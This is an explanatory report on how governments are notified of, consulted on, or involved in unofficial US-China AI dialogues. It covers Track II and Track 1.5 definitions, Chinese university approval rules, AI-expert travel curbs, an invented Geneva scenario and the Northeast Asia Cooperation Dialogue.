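# How governments are kept informed of unofficial AI talks between rival states

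## Unofficial AI talks and the degrees of government involvement

Unofficial AI talks are meetings at which scientists, former officials, company staff and policy experts from rival states discuss the risks of artificial intelligence without representing their governments. Most bring together Americans and Chinese, whose countries are home to the great majority of leading AI companies. The participants talk about AI-assisted hacking, biological weapons, military uses of AI and the chance that people lose control of advanced systems. The convener, a think tank, university or similar body, sets the topic, invites the participants and finds the money. Company staff sometimes attend, as they did at talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

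Governments usually know that an unofficial meeting is taking place, sometimes let officials attend, and often hear afterwards what people said. The more involved a government is in a meeting, the more its participants have to think about who is listening, and the more reason the other side has to treat their words as a sign of policy. Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments have been rarer, although the two agreed in September 2026 to establish an official AI dialogue, with a round set for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

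### Track I, Track II and the back channel

Track I is official diplomacy between representatives of governments. Track II is unofficial, and its participants hold no government post and carry no government instructions. Slim (2010), in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, credits Joseph Montville with coining the term "Track II" in 1981. Montville used it for almost any informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations that might help resolve their conflict. Slim, reviewing fourteen meetings between influential Americans and Iranians, uses a narrower definition. It requires participants to discuss policy problems and stay in regular touch with policymakers, so that policymakers can hear their ideas. Purely academic conferences do not qualify.

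Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who has written a book on unofficial talks, thinks they should never have been called "Track Two diplomacy". He argues in the magazine Canadian Government Executive that diplomacy belongs to people who represent the state, and that participants in unofficial talks do not represent it and should not try to. Their job is to step back from official positions, look at what drives the dispute and try out ideas that no official process could consider.

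Conveners usually apply the Chatham House Rule so that participants can speak freely. Participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there.

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may share what was said but not who said it. The Middle East Institute (MEI) in Washington holds its dialogues under the Rule and has also released reports on the main findings and points of discussion, according to MEI's *About Track II Dialogues*. A participant can brief a ministry on the same terms, so governments can still learn what was discussed at a meeting closed to the press.

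People often confuse unofficial dialogues with back channels. An explainer from the US Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that unofficial dialogues are often called "back channel" diplomacy, but Jones wants the terms kept apart. A back channel is quiet, official talk between governments, and the test is whether the participants are under instructions from governments that sent them. Talks held under such instructions are official even in a university seminar room, while talks without them are unofficial even if all the participants are retired ambassadors.

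Participants' job titles are also an unreliable guide to whether a government is involved. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, notes that journalists served as secret negotiators during the Cuban Missile Crisis, carrying messages that governments had sanctioned and could deny. Talks can also become official after they begin. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, opened a discreet contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela. The two men were already meeting when Coetsee told President P. W. Botha, whose authorization turned their talks into official secret negotiations. Wanis-St. John says secret Track II talks can likewise become a back channel once the participants have an official mandate and can make commitments for their side.

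Jones's test is harder to apply in practice because governments also use unofficial meetings to try out ideas. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council under President Biden, described a case in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Military-to-military talks between the United States and China had stopped after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Beran and colleagues used Track II dialogues to raise ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Presumably someone in those dialogues was putting forward an idea that came from the White House, and was perhaps under instructions in a loose sense. But Wanis-St. John's criterion is the power to commit, and a participant who only suggests an idea has no power to accept the reply. If "instructions" means a brief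 to negotiate, and not just a request to raise a subject, the dialogues still count as Track II, as Beran classified them.

### What counts as Track 1.5

Track 1.5 talks fall between official and unofficial, and the sources disagree outright about what the term means. Slim says the field's terminology is far from fixed.

USIP has the simplest definition of Track 1.5 talks: government officials, taking part in an unofficial capacity, meet with experts from outside government. USIP defines Track II talks as those with no government participation.

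Slim reports a narrower definition from Susan Allen Nan, a conflict-resolution scholar, in which most of the participants are officials acting in a private capacity and an unofficial third party runs the discussion. Such meetings usually take place in strict secrecy.

*Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia* (Longhini and Zimmerman, 2021) uses the term in nearly the opposite sense, for forums that non-state bodies organize with the backing and participation of states. Its examples are the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Leaders and ministers state policy publicly at these forums and hold private discussions on the side. The paper classes small closed meetings that officials attend in an "unofficial" capacity as Track II.

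These definitions can classify the same meeting differently. Suppose a university hosts a closed discussion between ten scholars and two serving officials who attend as individuals. USIP's definition makes this Track 1.5. Nan's does not, because the officials are a minority. Longhini and Zimmerman would call it Track II.

From here on, this report uses "Track 1.5" as USIP does, to mean unofficial talks that include serving officials who attend without formally representing their governments. An advantage of this definition is that it depends on a fact that someone in the room can check. Nan's definition requires a head count, and the one in Longhini and Zimmerman puts a minister's speech to the world's press in the same class as a private exchange. The drawback of USIP's definition is that it groups meetings with one silent official with meetings made up almost wholly of officials, although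 speaking in one is very different from speaking in the other.

Not everyone who uses the labels applies them consistently. USIP's *Track II Diplomacy*, a page about contacts with Iran, includes four meetings that the Pugwash Conferences, a long-running series on science and world affairs, convened in The Hague and Vienna in 2008. Serving Iranian officials took part, alongside former American ones. By USIP's own definition, those meetings were Track 1.5, at least on the Iranian side. A dialogue that its convener describes as "Track II" may therefore have included serving officials, so the list of participants is worth checking.

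### A ladder of government involvement

A better question than "which track?" is what each government actually did. The answers form a rough ladder, from no involvement to full control.

| The government is... | What that means | Who may speak for whom | Track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | No official knows of the meeting. | Participants speak only for themselves. | II |
| Told | A convener or participant informs officials, who neither approve nor object. | Participants speak for themselves and cannot claim official interest. | II |
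| Consulted | Officials comment beforehand on the topics, the timing or the people. | Participants may describe official concerns as they understand them, but still speak for themselves. | II |
| Giving permission | A government body clears the meeting, a participant or a text in advance. | Participants speak for themselves; the clearance covers the activity and does not endorse their opinions. | II |
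| Sending an observer | An official attends to listen. | The official speaks for nobody; the others speak for themselves, knowing that a government hears them. | 1.5 |
| Sending officials in a personal capacity | Serving officials join the discussion as individuals. | Each official speaks as an individual, and the words do not bind the government. | 1.5 |
| Giving instructions | The government sends people with a brief to carry out. | Participants speak for the government, whatever their job. | I, or a back channel if secret |

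The degrees of involvement can overlap, since a government may both clear a meeting and send an observer to it. Two governments may also be involved to different degrees in the same meeting, as the Pugwash example shows, and their delegations then face different risks when they speak. A retired American diplomat who misjudges a remark risks only personal embarrassment, while a serving Iranian official may have to answer to a superior for the same mistake.

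Unofficial talks can involve a great deal of contact with officials and still fall in the lower half of the scale of government involvement. The organizers of the U.S.-Iran dialogue that Slim studied consulted American officials before meetings and held briefings in both countries afterwards. The American co-conveners also met regularly with Iran's ambassador to the United Nations to report on the discussions. American participants had access to senior officials in the White House, the State Department and Congress. These contacts did not make them negotiators, because access to officials does not confer authority to negotiate on their behalf. But Iranian participants could expect a good point to reach Washington, which is a large part of why people attend such meetings.

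Permission is probably the level of government involvement that is easiest to misread. A government that clears a scholar to attend has approved the trip but not the scholar's views, which it may not even know. The other side still has some reason to read the clearance as a sign of interest, especially if the scholar's government closely monitors foreign contacts. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made a related point about the official (Track I) AI dialogue in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), saying that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China". For unofficial talks, the nearest evidence is a remark to NPR by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who belongs to the same professional circles, that Track II dialogues need some government support on both sides to work. If Kennedy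 is right, meetings that no government knows about may be the least useful, even if they allow the most freedom.

The presence of serving officials can make unofficial talks more or less candid. USIP's Jennifer Staats says that officials who attend in their personal capacity can go beyond government talking points and test policy ideas before those ideas enter the official process. Staats also says that discussion can be more open when no officials are present. Both can be true, because officials can speak more freely than they do at work, while the scholars beside them may speak less freely. This is one form of a wider trade-off, between being heard by governments and thinking independently of them, that practitioners call the autonomy dilemma.

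Governments keep some deniability at every level of involvement below the highest, meaning they can credibly say that a statement or meeting was not their own. Deniability is strongest at the lowest level. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Track II talks on AI, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that these dialogues let people explore possible overlaps in policy while governments have total deniability about the outcome. The word "total" fits a meeting of private citizens but would be an exaggeration for one where a serving official had spoken, even as an individual.

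### The AI dialogues of 2026

The longest-running US-China dialogue with a public record pairs Brookings with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two institutions began the dialogue, which covers AI and international security, in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The participants are former officials and experts without a government affiliation, as Ryan Hass of Brookings describes Track II in general. Edelman says of their standing, "we are not the government." The two sides have published three reports on AI terminology, because people who use the same word for different things can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. Edelman and Xiao Qian, the deputy director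 of CISS, presented the dialogue's work together at a United Nations conference in Geneva in summer 2026.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to discuss extreme risks and issue a public statement at the end. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), and Shanghai (22–25 July 2025), where Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were the best-known participants. In the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists mainly address governments, asking them to support AI safety institutes, emergency preparedness and independent research on how to verify safety claims. Publishing the statements lets the scientists reach officials without a private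 briefing, but it also lets their own governments read whatever they sign. The list ends with Shanghai, so it is uncertain whether the series met in 2026.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, holds talks on the digital economy, including AI, with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. It brought together former officials, academics, think-tank experts and people from industry, and Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American side. The discussions were off the record, but the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) gives the agreed conclusions and names the members of both delegations. The Chatham House Rule is stricter, since it would normally conceal who attended. The delegates noted a translation problem that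 also concerns Brookings and Tsinghua: the Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security" and does not match what Americans mean by AI security. They also called for more Track II talks to lay the groundwork for Track 1.5 and eventually Track I, and suggested a separate dialogue on commercial AI. The previous round was in October 2024, so a ninth would have fallen in the autumn of 2026 if the talks remained annual. NPR reported in September that the National Committee was running several Track II discussions.

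Less is public about the others. A co-director of the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the biographical note in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, May 2026). The note gives no dates, partners or names of participants. CSIS runs a broad economic dialogue that includes AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR of several substantive Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer of 2026, but didn't say who had convened them.

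None of these conveners advertises that serving officials take part, and on the public evidence their dialogues are all Track II. By contrast, the Asia Society's broader dialogue with the Chinese Communist Party's International Department is billed as Track 1.5. Feng (2026) reported in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* that Chinese officials were among its roughly 40 participants in Beijing in August 2026. Lesser degrees of government involvement in the AI dialogues are harder to tell from outside, because governments rarely announce that someone told them about a private seminar, and participants who needed permission to attend have little reason to mention it.

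The group of participants is also small. Xiao Qian both presented the Brookings-Tsinghua work in Geneva and served in the Chinese delegation at the National Committee's talks in Beijing. Jones warns that Track II can come to depend on a small elite whose members think too much alike. Overlapping membership is convenient for a government that wants to follow the talks, because one well-placed participant could report on several dialogues.

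## Telling governments before a meeting

Notice, consultation and permission are levels of government involvement that differ in how much power they give the office being contacted. They are easy to confuse in practice because a convener can use a single email for more than one of them.

Notice and consultation have no set form, so the table describes what each act involves when a convener keeps it separate from the others.

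| | Notice | Consultation | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the convener sends | A short note with the dates, place, subject, funder and institutions | A draft agenda and provisional list of names, with questions | A full application on the authority's own form |
| Who receives it | The office that handles relations with the other country, or the one leading official talks on the subject | The same offices | Whoever has power over the host or the traveller, often an employer first and then a ministry |
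| What the office can answer | Nothing, "no objection", or a warning | Comments on topics, timing and people, or questions it wants raised | Yes, no, or yes with conditions |
| What the answer commits it to | Nothing | Nothing formal, but officials who shaped an agenda will find the meeting harder to disown | Letting the activity go ahead as described, without endorsing anyone's views |

An official who does not reply to the convener's note may have no objection, may not have read it, or may want to be able to say later that the office never agreed to anything. A reply of "no objection" is only slightly stronger than silence, since it reflects the office's view on the day it answered, and a hacking scandal can change that view before the participants travel. If an official replies with a warning, the convener still decides whether to go ahead. Where participants need no permission, even a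 refusal has no legal force, though former officials who hope to return to government will probably heed it.

Officials also have reasons to want a say in unofficial talks. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) is based on a Princeton policy workshop's interviews with 80 organizers and participants in unofficial dialogues. It advises US officials to meet organizers and ask whether formal talks are neglecting an issue, or whether the dialogue should include another group. One of its examples is Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, where the organizers of unofficial talks consulted the official mediators from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. They also held meetings for people who were in the formal negotiations, and principles from those meetings eventually led to several joint declarations. It probably helped that the organizers consulted mediators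 rather than one of the parties.

It can be hard to know which office to notify. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side of official AI talks with China. Teams from the two countries discussed AI that September during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A convener who wrote only to the State Department would have missed the people running the official talks. In China, a university's application goes up to the Ministry of Education, so other ministries with an interest in AI may need a separate notice.

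### The Geneva company talks of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the talks. The participants discussed the risks of AI, investment in safety research and policy proposals connected with two official events, the UN Security Council meeting on AI that July and Britain's AI summit in November. The talks were secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024.

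Other outlets that retold the story disagree about what the governments did. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that White House, British and Chinese officials were briefed before the meetings went ahead. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* says the three governments were "fully aware" of the talks in advance. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) says the talks "received support from" the White House and British and Chinese officials.

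I would put little weight on "support".

Firstpost and Il Sole 24 Ore both cite an unnamed negotiator who was present, so they are probably paraphrasing the same remark, but only Firstpost describes the governments as backing the talks rather than knowing about them. None of the three accounts names an official or office that approved the talks, or mentions any conditions. Firstpost's wording may owe something to the Chinese embassy in London, which told the Financial Times after the two meetings that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance. That comment was about AI governance in general. On the public evidence, the three governments received notice of the talks, but there is no sign that any of them approved them.

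Staff of Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions may have needed permission to travel to Geneva. If so, a Chinese authority approved their trips, though it may not have approved the talks.

The notice to Britain makes sense because the participants in Geneva were discussing proposals for an AI summit that Britain was about to host and to which it had invited China. Companies can also know about talks without joining them. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to Firstpost. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also stayed away.

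### Who needs permission

American scholars generally need no government permission to attend a meeting abroad or host one at home, unless they hold a security clearance or a government post. The US government has more control over who enters the country. Good Authority, a politics site, has described US visa restrictions on Chinese scholars, including Wu Baiyi, who directed the American studies institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A US visa refusal does not keep a scholar out of a meeting in Geneva. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers, suggests Singapore and Switzerland as venues because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China.

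Chinese universities need approval to host foreigners, and the process is slow. Peking University's 2022 rules for international academic conferences (*北京大学关于在华举办国际学术会议的规定*) require a department's Party secretary and its head of foreign affairs to first vet the plan for academic content, ideology and secrecy. The research office, the international office, the university's Party propaganda department and a university leader must then approve it, and the Ministry of Education makes the final decision. Organizers must apply four months ahead, or five for a major meeting, and cannot hold the meeting or claim its costs without approval. The rules are written for conferences with people from three or more countries, but they also apply to bilateral meetings.

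Organizers at Peking University should in principle not invite senior foreign officials, former senior officials or embassy staff, and must seek approval in advance if they have a real need to. This is especially awkward for Track II talks, because their conveners want former senior officials to attend. *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019), from the university's school of international studies, extends the restriction to serving foreign officials of any rank and to military personnel.

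Tsinghua University is more important for AI because its Center for International Security and Strategy runs the dialogue with Brookings. *国际会议正式报批管理*, the university's approval procedure for international meetings, covers any meeting that a part of the university holds in mainland China with people from two or more countries, so it would cover a US-China dialogue in Beijing. The application must reach the higher authority at least three months before the organizers announce or commit to the meeting, or four months if the subject is sensitive. Until the approval arrives, they may not promise a foreign partner that the meeting will happen.

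Tsinghua's form requires each foreign participant's name, employer, nationality and post, a timed agenda, the sources of money and a description of any sensitive issues. Organizers must complete extra paperwork if a foreign non-governmental organization attends or pays. After approval, they cannot normally change the title, theme, size, place or dates without applying again, two months ahead. They also sign a pledge to keep track of what delegates say during the meeting and to report leaks or sensitive content to the university's secrecy office. A Chinese scholar who knows about the pledge has reason to be careful even if no official is in the room. The form also requires an epidemic-control plan for hybrid meetings, so it probably dates from the pandemic, and some details may have changed.

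The most sensitive meetings can require approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *国际会议的界定*, a set of definitions, classifies a bilateral meeting that touches China's "core interests" as major. Organizers of a major meeting must submit a plan a year ahead, which the Ministry of Education passes to the State Council. A dialogue on military AI could plausibly count as major.

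These conference rules do not seem to have changed much in 2025 or 2026. Changzhou University's *常州大学国际会议管理办法（试行）* (2025) still cites Education Ministry rules from 2006 and Finance Ministry rules from 2015. Universities define international meetings differently. Changzhou counts a meeting as international only if people from at least three countries, including China, attend, so a meeting of only US and Chinese participants would fall outside its definition but within Tsinghua's. A foreign convener therefore has to find out from the Chinese host which rules apply before anyone books travel. One American scholar wrote for the Cato Institute about flying to China for a conference on security issues and learning on arrival that the host needed higher-level approval to include foreigners. The sessions went ahead with only Chinese academics.

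### New limits on travel by AI experts

Some AI engineers in China who previously had only to report foreign trips now need permission to make them, while the rules for meetings have changed less. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers at private AI companies already had to report foreign trips but did not always need approval, according to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require people they consider strategically important in advanced AI work to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples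 of the companies affected.

It is unclear how many people the travel restrictions cover. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that nobody has explained whether they depend on seniority or role. The authorities have held passports among academics and public employees for years, but the focus on AI and the reach into private companies were new in 2026. A convener who wants a DeepSeek engineer at a meeting in Geneva should now assume that the Chinese state will decide whether the engineer comes.

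A further regulation took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Its Article 4, which the newsletter Sinocism has published with a translation, lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The ban is a penalty for a violation, and the article does not require anyone to apply before a trip. But it sets no maximum length for such a ban, whereas bans on its other grounds last from six months to three years. An AI researcher who is unsure which safety research counts as controlled technology therefore has a strong reason to avoid discussing technical detail abroad.

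### An invented example: ten weeks to Geneva

Governments have reason to worry about what experts might disclose. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that participants might spread know-how that helps a rival build more capable systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems already are. The second risk is especially serious in talks about hacking, where participants might let slip that the AI systems in a power grid are easy to fool and so show a rival where to attack. Guest and Williams think many useful topics avoid both risks, including company safety practices, national regulation and possible red lines.

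In this invented case, a Swiss institute plans a two-day meeting in Geneva on AI-enabled cyber incidents. Ten Americans and ten Chinese, all from outside government, will discuss what experts in each country would want to hear from the other country if an AI agent broke into a hospital network and nobody knew who had sent it. Two of the Americans are former officials, and two of the Chinese are engineers at a private AI company.

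| Time before the meeting | What Washington hears | What Beijing hears | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten weeks | The State Department and the Treasury get a one-page notice with the dates, subject, funder and institutions. It states that the institute is not asking for approval. | The foreign ministry gets the same page. The Chinese participants start their own applications for leave to travel. | Washington does not reply. Beijing acknowledges receipt. |
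| Four weeks | Both offices get the draft agenda and the names. The institute asks whether anything cuts across official talks. | The foreign ministry gets the same papers and the same question. | Washington would like the experts to discuss how fast a company could warn a foreign hospital. Beijing wants to drop a session on attribution, meaning how to establish who carried out an attack. |
| One week | Both offices get the final agenda, a contact number and the sentence that the institute will give to any journalist who asks. | The foreign ministry gets the same. | Nothing, and the institute does not chase a reply. |

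The institute puts Washington's question to all the participants instead of having the American delegation ask it. It keeps the attribution session but limits it to the kinds of evidence that would persuade an outside expert, and rules out discussion of past attacks. It tells everyone taking part that it changed the session after a government commented. The sentence for journalists reads: "We informed the governments concerned and did not ask them to endorse the meeting."

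The Chinese authorities might refuse, three weeks before the meeting, to let the two engineers travel. The institute could go ahead with the other eight Chinese participants, but it would lose the people who know how a Chinese company would handle such an incident. It should probably also cut the session on company procedures, since the Americans would describe theirs and hear little in return. If the authorities refuse to let the whole Chinese delegation travel, the institute can only postpone the meeting or try to exchange papers instead.

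An American objection works differently because the Treasury has no power to stop the meeting. Suppose it asks the institute to wait until after the next official round, and the two former officials withdraw to stay on good terms with their old colleagues. The institute then has to choose between meeting on time with less access to Washington and meeting later with both former officials present. If the objection is only about timing, a delay of a few weeks is worth accepting. If the Treasury dislikes the subject, the institute should ask which item worries it before changing anything.

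Ten weeks is enough only because the meeting is in Geneva, and would be too late for one at a Chinese university. Peking University's guide for organizers, *北京大学在华举办国际会议申办指南*, says the online system does not accept applications less than three months before a conference.

### How notice and consultation go wrong

Outsiders can mistake a government that has been told about a meeting for one that endorses it, as Firstpost's account of the 2023 talks illustrates. Allen and colleagues warn that US officials who appear to endorse a dialogue risk a backlash from Congress or domestic lobbies. Guest and colleagues note that President Johnson's administration kept its distance from the Pugwash Conferences because it feared attacks for dealing with communist stooges. If a convener sends the White House a one-page letter and then claims its support, staff there may ignore the next letter.

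Consultation can turn into a veto without anyone deciding it should. An official might suggest that a certain critic would be unhelpful, and the convener drops the critic to keep a good relationship. Next time, the convener doesn't invite any critics. The official has in effect chosen the guest list without having any formal power over it. This is harder to notice than a Chinese university's refusal, which comes from a known office.

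The opposite failure occurs when officials use the meeting to deliver a message. Testing an idea through a trusted participant, as Sarah Beran and colleagues did over military talks, can be harmless, and Allen and colleagues recommend it. But if the official also supplies the wording and expects an answer, the other delegation may be talking to a government without knowing it. Working very closely with officials also does not guarantee a result. In the 1995 Stockholm talks between Israelis and Palestinians, each team worked closely with senior officials on its own side. The talks helped produce an understanding of what a final agreement would contain, but formal negotiations did not follow.

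A convener may also tell one government and not the other. In US-China talks, the American government is more likely to be the uninformed one, because Chinese participants often have to tell the state about a meeting to attend it. If the meeting is at Tsinghua, the host's application includes the full list of American participants. Unless someone writes to Washington, officials there may know less about their own citizens' plans than officials in Beijing do. The convener can easily fix this by sending Washington the same list and agenda that the Chinese host submits.

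The reverse case, in which an American convener briefs the White House and tells nobody in Beijing, is rarer but more dangerous for individuals. Chinese officials who find out later may suspect an American operation, and the Chinese participants would face questions when they return home.

### The case for telling nobody

Some conveners might reasonably prefer to tell no government. That gives participants the most freedom and governments the most deniability, and officials cannot veto a meeting they do not know about. Secrecy can also protect people, since a list of names can leak from any office that receives it. Allen and colleagues point out that in Middle East talks a leak can endanger participants' families.

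Guest and colleagues think it is neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' identities from governments in US-China talks on AI, even where hiding them from the public makes sense. They also warn that officials may mistake the participants' efforts for unauthorized foreign policy, and that the reaction could damage the careers and credibility of people who care about safety. An official has more reason to react that way after first learning of a meeting from a newspaper than after receiving a letter about it two months earlier.

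Keeping a meeting secret from governments may also add less candour than it seems to. Samm Sacks told NPR that people at unofficial talks discuss sensitive issues more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. The Chatham House Rule and closed sessions protect that freedom against press coverage, whether or not a ministry knows the date. And governments can only use ideas they hear about. In the conversation Brookings published, R. David Edelman argued that serving officials lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and rely on outside experts to explore new directions.

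The argument for secrecy is stronger where a government would punish its citizens for attending at all. Even then, a convener should not necessarily help them attend in secret, because the participants would bear most of the risk of being discovered. A Chinese engineer who needs approval and travels without it could lose the right to travel again, while an American at the same meeting would have broken no rule. The convener should at least ask the Chinese participants what they are required to report, and use their answers to decide how much of the meeting can be kept secret.

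## Officials who attend in a personal capacity

Serving officials who join unofficial talks usually attend in a personal capacity, so what they say does not bind their government. If an American diplomat at such a meeting suggests a hotline for AI accidents, the US government is not committed to setting one up.

Attending in a personal capacity protects the government more than it protects the official. Secrecy law and the employer's rules on speaking to outsiders still apply to everything the official says. A clumsy remark may well reach the official's supervisor, since the official's own delegation will have heard it. The convener cannot stop the supervisor or a promotion board from holding it against the official.

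Attending in a personal capacity can also let people join meetings they could not take part in officially. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee about a Track 1.5 meeting on Syria where the official opposition was not represented, but people from several opposition groups attended in their personal capacities (transcript on openparliament.ca).

### What an official can say

Suppose the Swiss institute in the earlier example also invites a serving State Department official to its Geneva meeting on AI-enabled cyber incidents, which would make it a Track 1.5 meeting. The remarks below are invented. The official could safely make the first three but not the last three.

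| The official... | Example | Why it is safe or unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains existing policy | "Our published guidance asks companies to warn the victim first. People abroad often read it the other way round." | The policy is already public, and the official only explains how to read it. |
| Reacts to an idea | "A hotline between ministries would be too slow for this." | This is one person's judgement, and Washington remains free to like the hotline. |
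| Asks a hypothetical | "If one of our companies warned your hospital directly, would that cause trouble?" | A question promises nothing, though it does show what is on the official's mind. |
| Makes an offer | "We'll send you our list of attacked hospitals if you send us yours." | Only someone with a mandate can trade on a government's behalf. |
| Makes a commitment | "We will answer any warning within six hours." | The government would have to honour the promise or disown the official. |
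| Reveals undecided policy | "The White House has two plans, and the second will probably win." | The official gives away colleagues' confidential advice and weakens the government's hand. |

The rule against revealing undecided policy is the hardest to apply because, as USIP's Jennifer Staats pointed out, officials can also use these meetings to test ideas before they become policy. They can do this within the rule by raising an idea as their own, without revealing whether anyone in government is considering it. For example, an official may ask "What would you think of a six-hour deadline?" but may not say "we are considering a six-hour deadline". Even so, an alert listener who hears the question will suspect that the government is considering one.

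Jones argues in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that unofficial talks cannot replace official ones. Even if the diplomat in Geneva and a Chinese counterpart agree that six hours is about right, each still has to persuade a ministry at home.

### How Asian security talks used it

Officials attended unofficial talks in Asia in a personal capacity long before anyone held talks about AI. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, which began in 1980, brought together business people, academics and officials, with the officials attending privately. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which dates from 1993, extended the practice from trade to security.

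The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue (NEACD) is the best publicly documented of these dialogues. Susan Shirk, a China specialist, founded it in 1993 at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). It brings together China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas, although North Korea attended only occasionally between 2002 and 2016. Officials must take part in their personal capacity, and all discussion is off the record. IGCC's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* (2026) explains that these rules let participants explore ideas without having them mistaken for government policy.

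*A Review of the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, 1993-2006* (Cheung, 2006) reports that a delegation normally had five members: a policy-level official from the foreign ministry, another from the defence ministry, a uniformed officer and two academics. The ministries generally sent people at about the level of an American deputy assistant secretary, or office directors when officials at that level were too busy. Three of the five therefore worked for the state, which fits Shirk's remark that Track 1.5 means more officials than private people.

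The two academics are useful because they can criticize their own government's policy in front of foreigners, which a serving official can rarely do. The official then has to answer the criticism while the other delegations listen. Haggard (2024), in *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, writes that some of the more interesting exchanges come from disagreements inside a single delegation.

Each meeting opened with the foreign ministry officials presenting their countries' policies and their worries about other countries' policies. Other participants then questioned them, which Cheung describes as usually the liveliest part. Any spokesman could give the presentations, so attending in a personal capacity matters mainly for the answers, which nobody in the capital has had a chance to approve.

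The convention also let a cautious government try the forum with little commitment. China agreed to take part only on the eve of the first meeting, and sent a second secretary from its Washington embassy. In the early years its delegates vetoed any proposal that might have made NEACD more of an institution. Younger Chinese diplomats later came to see the meetings as useful to China, and the Chinese army has sent officers since 1995. North Korea's first delegation, in 2002, had one foreign ministry official and three researchers, only one of whom answered questions. Two years later the North Koreans were participating fully.

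In December 1997 the participants in the dialogue endorsed eight principles for relations among the region's states. A group of academics under a Chinese chair had spent two years preparing the principles, which cover sovereignty, human rights and freedom of navigation. Officials could accept them as individuals without binding any government. China's defence white paper of 2000 still gave China some of the credit for the agreement, so a government can get good publicity from a text that does not bind it.

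South Korea's foreign ministry tried several times to make the dialogue official. Under one of its proposals, officials would have attended in a personal capacity until lunch on the second day, then represented their governments in Track I talks that afternoon.

NEACD's Defense Information Sharing meetings bring together serving and retired officers, and the agenda for May 2024 included the growing role of AI in defence. Ryan (2024) reported in *Northeast Asia Rivals Come Together to Discuss Geopolitical Fault Lines* that officers, officials and academics from the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea came to Tokyo that month.

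### The chief negotiators in Tokyo, 2006

From 2003 the same six countries also met officially, in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. NEACD let them keep talking between rounds, and Haggard writes that the distinction between the two blurred. The overlap was useful at first. After NEACD's April 2004 meeting, a senior American diplomat told Shirk that it had been a chance to explain to the North Koreans what Washington had meant to convey at the official talks. The US and North Korean delegations also met separately straight afterwards.

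By April 2006 the official talks had stalled. NEACD met in Tokyo on 10 and 11 April, with the Japan Center for International Exchange (JCIE) as its Japanese secretariat, according to JCIE's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*. This time the United States, South Korea and North Korea sent their chief nuclear negotiators, Christopher Hill, Chun Young Woo and Kim Kye Gwan. Kim's delegation had nine members instead of the usual five. More than 100 media organizations covered the event.

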